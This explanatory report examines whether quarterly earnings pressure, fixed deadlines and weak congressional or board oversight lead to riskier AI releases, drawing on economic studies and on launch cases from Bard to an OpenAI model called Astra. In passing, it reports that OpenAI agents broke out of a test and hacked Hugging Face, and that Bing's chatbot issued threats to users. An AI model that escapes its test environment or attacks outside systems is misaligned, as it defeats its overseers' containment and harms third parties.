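# Short corporate planning cycles, congressional hearings and the release of risky AI systems

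## Who decides that an AI system is released, and how often do overseers look?

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems decide for themselves when to release them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Deployment means making an AI system available for real use by the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own system, often begins well before any outsider gets access.

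A company's board of directors and, in the United States, Congress oversee these decisions from outside day-to-day management, but both work on slower schedules than the releases. Critics also complain that executives who answer for each quarter's results will rush out risky systems, and that the legislators who question those executives know too little about the systems to notice. Both complaints are plausible, but people repeat them more often than they test them.

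### From training to public access

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI published a good deal about the weeks before the launch. OpenAI applied the rules in its safety framework, which is a developer's own written rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model heading for the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

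In early August, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking, and the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that level covers a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Management stopped all Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

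At about the same time, OpenAI faced a second problem, as other OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. It also held back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that the run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The launch came two days later.

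Management made every decision to stop or restart in that sequence. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards, and senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then "provides oversight of these decisions". The committee dates from May 2024 and oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). The company has said that the committee and the full board can delay a launch over safety concerns, but the written procedure does not require directors to approve a release.

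These rules are still changing. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May of that year, has a separate section on "systemic risk acceptance determination", the step at which someone who works for the developer judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Outsiders see some models before release. OpenAI, for example, planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment. Their findings can inform the decision to deploy, but no federal statute gave them a veto. The public gets its main account of a model at launch, usually in a system card, which is the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Internal deployment has no launch day, so there is no natural moment to publish such a report.

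The powers to stop a release in the United States look like this:

| Who | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Can halt training, internal use or the launch at any time | Can restrict or withdraw access |
| Board | Can delay a launch or replace the chief executive | Can order a change of course |
| Federal regulator | Has no general licence to grant or refuse; can test models if developers agree | Can investigate and sue under existing law, for instance over deceptive claims |
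| Court | Can issue an injunction if someone brings a valid legal claim | Can award damages or order changes |
| Congress | Can pass a law that sets conditions; has no vote on a single release | Can demand documents, question executives and legislate |

Some laws impose duties when the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), passes a set level called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and report risks, but crossing the threshold does not mean it needs approval to release the model.

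### The quarterly rhythm

American securities law requires a listed company to publish its results for each of the first three quarters and for the full year. Executives usually discuss the results with analysts, who have published forecasts of them. Companies tend to set internal sales targets on the same calendar, and boards commonly schedule meetings around it. The quarterly review cycle is this three-month rhythm of earnings reports, internal targets and board meetings. The law requires only the reports; companies choose their own targets and most of their meeting dates.

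Even the legal requirement to report quarterly may loosen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates listed companies, has proposed letting them choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports, though it had not adopted the plan as of late November 2026. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), Catherine Schrand and colleagues argued that the agency overstates the plan's benefits and understates its harms.

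Supporters of longer intervals worry about short-termism, which means improving results in the current period by giving up greater value or accepting greater risk later. Economists have studied whether quarterly reporting causes short-termism, mostly in industries other than AI.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft report quarterly. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as xAI's owner, now does too, having listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, with an offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was still private at the start of December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it had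 moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027.

An AI company can face quarterly pressure from investors even before it lists its shares. While still private, Anthropic told its backers that third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50 per cent on the previous three months, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Short product cycles add to the pressure. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, drawing on the prospectus, reported that more than 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. For a company with that mix of revenue, skipping a release would probably hurt sales within two quarters, whoever owned its shares. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

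Listing has made Anthropic's results public, including its change from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But the new shareholders cannot vote the management out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors.

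How far the trust would resist commercial pressure is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the documents as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He calls the trust a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

If quarterly pressure does reach Anthropic's release decisions, it will more likely come through the share price than through shareholder votes. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, and a low share price makes raising money more expensive. The Tech Portal reported that most earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, and the co-founders and largest holders up to 365. These waits give many people a reason to care about the price in particular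 months, though nobody has yet shown that the price affects launch dates.

### What Congress can do

Congress could require by law that every frontier model get a government licence before release, but as of September 2026 it had not. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

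Congress also sets the budgets of the agencies that test models and police companies, and of the nonpartisan support agencies that supply it with research, such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. These budgets can strengthen or weaken oversight for years, but they rarely affect a launch planned for next month.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. If a company refuses, the committee can begin contempt proceedings, but enforcement then usually depends on the Justice Department or a court. More often, a committee holds a hearing, where its members question invited or summoned witnesses. A hearing can embarrass a chief executive or draw out a promise that other people later hold the company to. It has no legal effect on whether a model stays on sale, and OpenAI did not need a vote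 in Congress to release Astra.

### Four launches to one meeting

Anthropic had four launch dates in the third quarter of 2026: July 24, September 1, September 22 and September 28. The gaps between them were 39, 21 and 6 days. A board that met once a quarter and held its meeting on October 1 would have had all four launches to consider at once, 69 days after the first and three days after the last.

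The assumption of a single meeting is probably too harsh, since directors can join a call at a day's notice and a committee can follow one model closely while the full board reviews the accounts. A modest upgrade to an existing model may also need far less attention than a new model with new abilities. The four-to-one ratio therefore measures workload and is weak evidence of how many risky decisions the board missed.

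Across the industry, the median leading model stays at the top of the research institute Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for about seven weeks before another overtakes it. By rough arithmetic, the lead changes a little under twice in a 13-week quarter and about fifteen times in a two-year Congress. The figure counts changes of leader rather than launches, so it doesn't measure any one board's workload. It is closer to measuring the workload of a legislator, who has to keep up with every developer at once.

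Astra is the clearer example, because less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra's hacking ability and its release. Overseers who met only on July 1 and October 1 would have missed the whole episode. OpenAI's standing safety committee is one solution, provided it meets when evidence arrives rather than on a fixed schedule.

More frequent meetings would help only if overseers learned of incidents in time to discuss them. The reporting delay, the time between an incident and when an overseer or the public learns of it, can be longer than the gap between two launches. A board that meets monthly but hears of problems after ten weeks could still learn of them too late to act before the next launch.

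### Two claims, and what would test them

The first claim is that short horizons make releases riskier. Evidence for it would include launches that cluster before the end of a quarter, safety tests that managers cut short to meet a date, or internal messages in which employees give revenue as the reason for such decisions. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of otherwise similar companies with different reporting duties, showing that the ones with shorter horizons release less safely. The claim would be weaker if private and listed developers behaved alike, or if companies regularly accepted expensive delays. OpenAI's August pause is only weak evidence against it, because OpenAI was private and had just had a very public accident.

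Competition is the main rival explanation. A company may rush because another lab is about to launch, and it would do so under any reporting calendar. Anthropic's launch on September 1 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic could publish its prospectus as soon as the following week, though the company did not do so until October 26. At the launch, Anthropic promised that its new models would bring 85 per cent fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions. Judged by timing alone, that promise is consistent with courting investors, chasing OpenAI's customers, or simply having built a more accurate filter.

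The second claim is that overseers' lack of knowledge weakens oversight. It starts from an information asymmetry, meaning that the overseen party knows much more about the matter than the overseer. Nobody seriously disputes that one exists here, but how much it matters is an open question. If the claim is right, less informed members will grandstand more in hearings, using question time to make political statements rather than to obtain information. They will also draw out less analytical information, meaning testimony that contains testable claims about a policy. Evidence that informed directors or legislators reach different decisions, and that those decisions turn out better, would support the claim more strongly.

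It would count against the claim if ignorant overseers did well by relying on expert staff, or if expert overseers did no better than anyone else. The second result would need careful interpretation, because knowledge is easy to confuse with power. A committee of computer scientists would still have had no vote on Astra, so its failure to stop the release would not show whether its members' knowledge was useful. A fair test has to compare overseers who hold the same powers but differ in what they know.

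## Do quarterly targets and fixed deadlines lead to riskier decisions?

Economists who study short-termism start by asking why it happens at all. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits. If a chief executive cancels a worthwhile safety test to improve this quarter's figures, the company is worth less, and alert investors ought to mark its shares down. An executive who cares about the share price should therefore run the test. On this view, short-termism happens only if investors are gullible or managers' pay depends on the wrong numbers.

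*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers sacrifice future earnings to raise current ones, even though investors are rational and the managers own shares.

### Why a manager skips a worthwhile test

Suppose a company can run a safety test that costs 10 now and avoids an expected loss of 15 in two years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the avoided loss is worth about 12.4 today, so the test leaves the company 2.4 better off. But investors can't see whether the company ran the test, only its profit, which is 90 with the test and 100 without.

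Investors also use this year's profit to forecast profits in later years. Suppose they treat a fifth of any surprise as permanent. An extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 at this discount rate, so a profit surprise of 1 changes the company's market value by a fifth of that, or 2, and a surprise of 10 changes it by 20.

| | Manager runs the test (profit 90) | Manager skips the test (profit 100) |
|---|---|---|
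| Investors expect the test | No surprise, no change in value | Profit 10 too high, value rises by 20 |
| Investors expect no test | Profit 10 too low, value falls by 20 | No surprise, no change in value |

Whatever investors expect, skipping the test leaves the market value 20 higher than running it. An owner who never intends to sell will pay 10 for the test to save 12.4. A manager who plans to sell some shares this year collects part of the 20 and leaves the buyer with part of the later loss. With these numbers, any manager who will sell more than about 7.4 per cent of their holding gains by skipping the test.

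Investors can work this out, so they assume every company skips the test and take the expected loss off every share price. Skipping the test therefore deceives nobody, but a manager who ran it anyway would report 90 to investors who expected 100, and the shares would fall. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. Every company ends up 2.4 poorer than it would be if managers could prove they had done the test.

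Stein's own version is more general. The manager "borrows" an amount of profit b from next year, and c(b) is the profit the company gives up next year as a result. In equilibrium:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that the manager sells at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current profit when they forecast later profits. The left-hand side is next year's cost of the last unit borrowed. When π is zero, that cost equals 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. With r at 10 per cent, π at 10 per cent and α at 0.2, the cost is about 1.47. The manager then turns down hidden investments that return less than 47 per cent, although a patient owner would accept any that return more than 10 per cent.

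Under the equation, trouble also depends on two conditions. First, the investment has to be hard for outsiders to see, so a new factory is fairly safe, while spending recorded under general operating costs is not. Second, current profit has to be informative about the future. Stein expected start-ups to feel less earnings pressure for this reason, and repeated a money manager's joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." π need not mean that the manager personally sells shares, because a company that must soon issue new stock to pay for its plans has the same reason to care about today's price.

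Stein offered the suggestive case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that had been investing in small technology firms whose losses did not reduce its own reported profits. In 1985 a change in accounting standards put those losses on its income statement. These investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. Stein said only that it would be interesting to see whether this one company was typical.

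The economist Michael Jensen made the main opposing argument at the time, that pressure from the stock market stops managers from wasting money on pet projects. He pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments, which seems odd if the market punishes long-term spending. Stein replied that short-sighted managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects, so an announcement should be good news. The price rise is therefore consistent with both theories. Most of the later evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because a spending cut looks the same in the accounts whether the project was valuable or wasteful.

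### What executives admit and what companies cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 firms, and 78 per cent of respondents said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Later papers often cite the figure as the share who would sacrifice value to hit a target, which is slightly different. The executives described small or moderate sacrifices to hit targets. Most thought they were making the right choice, given how harshly the market treats a company that misses by a cent or two, and this is close to the trap in Stein's model.

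Only about one in ten of the executives who received the survey answered it. Graham and colleagues also acknowledged that people may repeat what they learned in business school, and that beliefs don't always match actions. Still, executives have little to gain from admitting that they give in to pressure, so they seem unlikely to have made it up. The survey shows that many respondents feel the pressure and think it legitimate to give in to it, but not how much value they destroy by doing so.

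Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed them, using about 1,500 mostly large firms between 1990 and 2018. Companies report profits just above the forecast far more often than just below it, which suggests that some find a way to close a small gap. Growth in research and development (R&D) spending was 4.4 percentage points lower at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it, and growth in patents over the next four years was 23 per cent lower.

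Spending on plant and equipment showed no clear difference. Accounting rules may explain why. A company subtracts R&D spending from profit at once but spreads the cost of a building over many years, so cancelling a building does little to raise this year's profit. Top executives also had an incentive to meet forecasts, since those at firms that just met them earned 3.6 per cent more and were less likely to leave in the following year.

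Terry warned that these comparisons are not causal evidence. Firms choose whether to land above or below the target, and a healthier firm can more easily make a cut that takes it above. His investment comparison also used full-year forecasts, so it is more relevant to profit targets in general than to quarterly ones.

Companies can also reach a target by adjusting their accounts without changing the business. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, studied mergers between brokerage firms, which change the set of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to the company itself. Earnings moved one for one with the resulting change in forecasts, and the movement came from accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after cash changes hands. The executives in Graham and colleagues' study, however, had said that they preferred real cuts to accounting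 adjustments. If Shore is right, companies respond to some of the pressure that worries critics by adjusting their accounts, which is a problem for investors but doesn't make a product more dangerous.

The cleanest evidence on motive comes from the dates when executives' shares vest, or become free to sell. Boards mostly set those dates years in advance, so the timing has little to do with whether a company has good projects in a particular quarter. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that investment growth slowed in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vested. A one standard deviation increase in vesting shares went with an annualised fall in investment growth equal to 0.2 per cent of the company's assets, or 11 per cent of its average investment rate. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance,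 and chief executives sold shares shortly afterwards.

Edmans and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Boards might have scheduled the shares to vest when they expected fewer opportunities, but the result held for grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. The approaching sale might instead have pushed the chief executive to cut waste, but then other costs should have improved too, and they didn't. Even so, Edmans (2019) conceded in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it remains difficult to prove that such cuts erode long-term value. The study supports the claim that near-term share prices change real decisions more strongly than the claim that those decisions are bad.

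### When the cost is an injury

Workplace injuries are a closer comparison for AI safety than R&D cuts, because an injury is itself a harm, while a lower R&D budget does not necessarily make a product riskier. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to the earnings of the companies that owned each workplace.

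Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with other companies. The records covered 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was about 1 worker in 24 at the companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, and 1 in 27 at the others. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 per cent.

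They found signs of two ways that targets could lead to injuries. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each worker produced more, which fits with people working faster or longer. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so discretionary spending is only a rough proxy for spending on safety.

The link between targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In all three settings, injuries are more expensive or harder to ignore. This pattern is some of the best evidence that pressure to meet targets leads to injuries, because it would not obviously appear if busy periods simply coincided with companies narrowly beating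 their earnings targets.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15 per cent more toxins when they were close to their earnings forecasts. It also describes a 2020 study in which injury rates fell in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. But the buyers may have wanted a clean safety record for the resale, so escaping quarterly forecasts may not fully explain the drop.

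Scrutiny from analysts seems to help in some respects, and this finding complicates the account most. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, with the strongest relationship at companies with weak internal governance. Managers there also talked about safety more on earnings calls. The two results can both be true, because a forecast that a company is about to miss may encourage corner-cutting, while the analysts who write forecasts also ask awkward questions. A reform that drove analysts away would remove this scrutiny as well as the pressure to meet forecasts.

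### Deadlines without shareholders

Fixed deadlines can affect safety even in organizations without shareholders. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for deciding on new drugs. Approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before those dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

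The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the withdrawal figure runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the study's data and conclusion in the same journal a few months later.

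If the result holds, it is more troubling for AI than the studies of profit targets, because the drug reviewers had scientific training, legal power to refuse approval and no stake in the product. A deadline alone apparently changed which drugs they approved. Difficult applications may take longer to review, which would put riskier drugs near the deadline even if nobody rushed, but without a deadline reviewers could have kept asking questions about those drugs.

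### Is the harm large, and is impatience the cause?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people exaggerate the damage from stock-market short-termism. R&D has grown as a share of the economy over recent decades, when it should have shrunk if impatient shareholders were keeping American companies from investing. Investors also valued companies such as Amazon, which spent years reinvesting instead of showing profits, among the highest in history. And money that one company pays out to shareholders can go to a younger company with better ideas, so a cut at one firm need not hurt the economy.

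These are good arguments against the sweeping version of the complaint, but they are weaker against the narrow version, in which managers occasionally cut things that investors can't see. National R&D totals could keep rising while individual companies skipped tests. Terry's estimates fall between the two positions. Using a model of the whole economy fitted to his data, he calculated that short-term pressure slows American growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1 per cent. In the same model, the pressure raises the value of companies by about 1 per cent because it restrains managers who enjoy running large research projects, so shareholders would have no reason to relieve it.

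Roe's second objection, which matters more for risky technology, is that critics blame short horizons for harm that comes from selfishness. A factory that pollutes a river harms the people downstream, and its owner may be happy to go on polluting for fifty years. In the earlier safety test example, suppose that only 9 of the expected loss of 15 falls on the company and the other 6 falls on strangers. The company's share is worth about 7.4 today, which is less than the test costs. A longer horizon wouldn't lead the company to run the test, because even an owner who never sells a share would skip it.

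The test is still worth running for society as a whole, since it costs 10 and avoids 12.4 in harm. But the remedy in that case is to make the company bear the harm it does to others, through liability or regulation. Blaming a bad decision on quarterly pressure therefore requires showing that the company would have chosen differently with a longer horizon, which most anecdotes about reckless launches don't do.

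### Would less frequent reports help?

The most direct test is to change how often companies must report and see how their decisions change. In the United States, regulators and stock exchanges moved companies from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied this change in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018) and found that investment fell by an economically large amount at companies that had to report more often, compared with similar companies whose schedule stayed the same.

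More recent evidence comes from Britain, which required listed companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), found no significant effect on investment from either change. However, the British rule was a mild form of quarterly reporting, since it required only a short narrative statement, not full accounts. Fewer than 10 per cent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly statements by the end of 2015, and those that stopped tended to lose analyst coverage. That so few stopped may be the more useful finding, since it suggests that most companies thought investors wanted the updates.

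The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, concluded in 2025 that pay cycles cause more short-termism than reporting frequency does. That agrees with the vesting study, in which investment changed depending on when executives could sell their shares, while the reporting calendar stayed the same. The institute isn't neutral on reporting frequency, because its members use quarterly reports in their work.

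This evidence bears directly on the SEC's plan to make quarterly reports optional. The proposal, published on May 5, would let companies file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Davis Polk's *SEC proposes making quarterly reporting optional* traces the idea to a 2018 request for comments, which the agency did not follow up on until 2025, when President Trump urged it to. The proposal would change how often companies report but not what they must disclose.

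Public comments were due by July 6, according to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*. Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reported that the CFA Institute and two groups representing financial advisers and planners had warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for clients. In late November, A&O Shearman expected final rules on some of the agency's main proposals in early 2027, but doubted that the wider programme would outlast the current administration (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

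Even if the SEC adopts the rule, companies may keep publishing results every three months. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies in Lieu of Quarterly Reporting*, companies that switch could still publish first- and third-quarter figures in earnings releases. If American companies behave as British ones did, most will. The change would also be a poor test of how reporting frequency affects investment, because companies would choose their own schedule, and those that chose the longer one would probably differ from the rest in other ways that affect how they invest.

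### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the program's reliance on a single sensor among the causes of the first crash.

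In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its majority staff's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX. The report described heavy pressure on cost and schedule as Boeing tried to catch up with the Airbus A320neo, which was already winning orders. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator training for pilots. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, as a minor addition.

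In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Some of those employees knew about the test, but according to the committee staff, none told the agency.

The investigation shows how schedule pressure and a regulator's dependence on the manufacturer can compound each other. Pressure gave Boeing's managers a reason to play down a problem, and delegation meant that the regulator relied on Boeing to hear about it. But the report reconstructs a single failure and doesn't compare it with aircraft that were built under similar pressure and flew safely. The deadline also came mainly from a competitor. The same events could have happened without quarterly reporting, because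 Boeing would have lost orders to Airbus under an annual calendar too.

The comparison with AI is limited in other ways. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, but no American agency has that power over a frontier model. Aviation engineers worked to a standard under which a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A crash is also hard to miss. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, whereas harm from an AI system may be spread across thousands of users who never learn of each other's experiences. AI is easier to correct when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can change or withdraw the model within hours. It can't do this with copies that people have already downloaded.

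### What carries over to AI developers

Almost all of the corporate evidence comes from listed companies, most of them large and not working at the frontier of technology. OpenAI has never had public shareholders, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. But in Stein's model, short-termism comes from needing a good valuation soon, so it can also arise in private companies that raise money every few months. Anthropic was in a similar position after its listing because it had made large commitments to buy computing capacity.

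However, Stein expected current profit to matter little at young companies whose value depends on products that don't exist yet, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well. Their investors probably learn more from revenue growth and from how a new model compares with its rivals. If so, developers are tempted to launch sooner, and the main drawback of a safety test is the weeks it takes. The example still works with launch dates in place of profits, provided outsiders can't tell how thorough the testing was.

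The R&D results apply poorly to AI developers. Listed companies under pressure cut research, while AI developers have been raising enormous sums to spend on it, so their overall budgets show little sign of underinvestment. Any short-termism should show up in less visible places, such as the length of a test period, the number of staff who look for dangerous behaviour, or the time outside evaluators get with a model. Terry's account of discipline could even reverse the usual worry about short-term pressure, since a chief executive who wants the prestige of the largest model might build more cautiously if shareholders insisted on profits.

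The injury and drug studies are more relevant to AI releases because they measure harm rather than spending. The drug study's finding doesn't depend on shareholders, so it applies as readily to a private developer that has promised a launch date. The injury study suggests that targets do less damage when someone makes accidents expensive for the company. For many of the harms that worry AI researchers, such as a stranger using a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer may pay for only a small part of the damage. Roe's distinction then applies fully, and patient investors would not be enough to make the company careful.

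Anthropic's listing makes it possible to test the vesting result on an AI company. The last restrictions on share sales by its earlier shareholders end in mid-May 2027 for most of them and in November 2027 for the co-founders and largest holders. Like vesting dates, these dates were fixed in advance. If share prices influence safety decisions, testing periods should shorten or launches should cluster in the weeks before those dates. A handful of launches at one company can't prove much either way, and only the company's own records would show whether a test had been cut short.

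## Has short-term pressure changed when AI systems were released?

In several well-documented cases, companies launched AI systems sooner than some of their own testers wanted. When a reason is recorded, it is usually competition from a rival's product. The evidence linking these launches to quarterly earnings is much weaker, and is mostly that some of the companies had public shareholders.

People often conflate three pressures that could speed up a launch. Managers may want revenue before the quarter ends, they may want to beat or catch up with a rival, or they may need an impressive model to attract investors. A company seeking quarterly revenue would probably favour whatever brings in money soonest. A company competing with a rival is likely to watch the rival's launch dates, and might even delay revenue to catch up. The need for capital would probably matter most before a funding round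 or share listing, and ease once the money arrives.

### Bing and Bard, early 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted a race between Google and Microsoft to add a similar chatbot to web search. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day.

Bing's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it produced insults, threats and declarations of love. On February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, explaining that long sessions could confuse the model. The company had already had some warning, because in November 2022 a user with access to an early test version had complained on a Microsoft support forum about hostile replies.

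Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge at the launch that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The New York Times later reported an internal email in which another executive, Sam Schillace, called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Together, these statements are good evidence that Microsoft put speed first because of competition from Google, though neither shows that anyone cut a particular test.

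The release of Google's Bard is better documented. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and on 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the company's responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to speed up launches. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Products still had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

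Employees who tried Bard before the launch said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled them. Gennai said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. In both accounts, Google went ahead after reviewers raised risks. Some other employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

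Bard is the best-documented case of a company lowering a release standard to move faster, and the reason was competition with rivals. Shareholders may have added to the pressure, because they were watching that competition closely. On February 8, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. In that instance, though, investors punished the company for rushing. The Bloomberg account does not link the launch to an earnings report.

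### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time, so quarterly earnings reports can't explain the launch date. The only evidence that the conference influenced it is that the two were a day apart. There is better evidence of what happened to the model's testing.

In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post investigation in which three people familiar with the matter described pressure on OpenAI's safety staff to meet a date that company leaders had set. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework, and staff fitted the tests into a single week. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

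A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team accepted part of this. He said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team had decided not to do it that way again. Staff had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

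The fallback was a real safeguard, but it also suggests that the launch date was firm. A bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but probably not when. The drug reviewers in Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's study could at least refuse an application when the deadline came.

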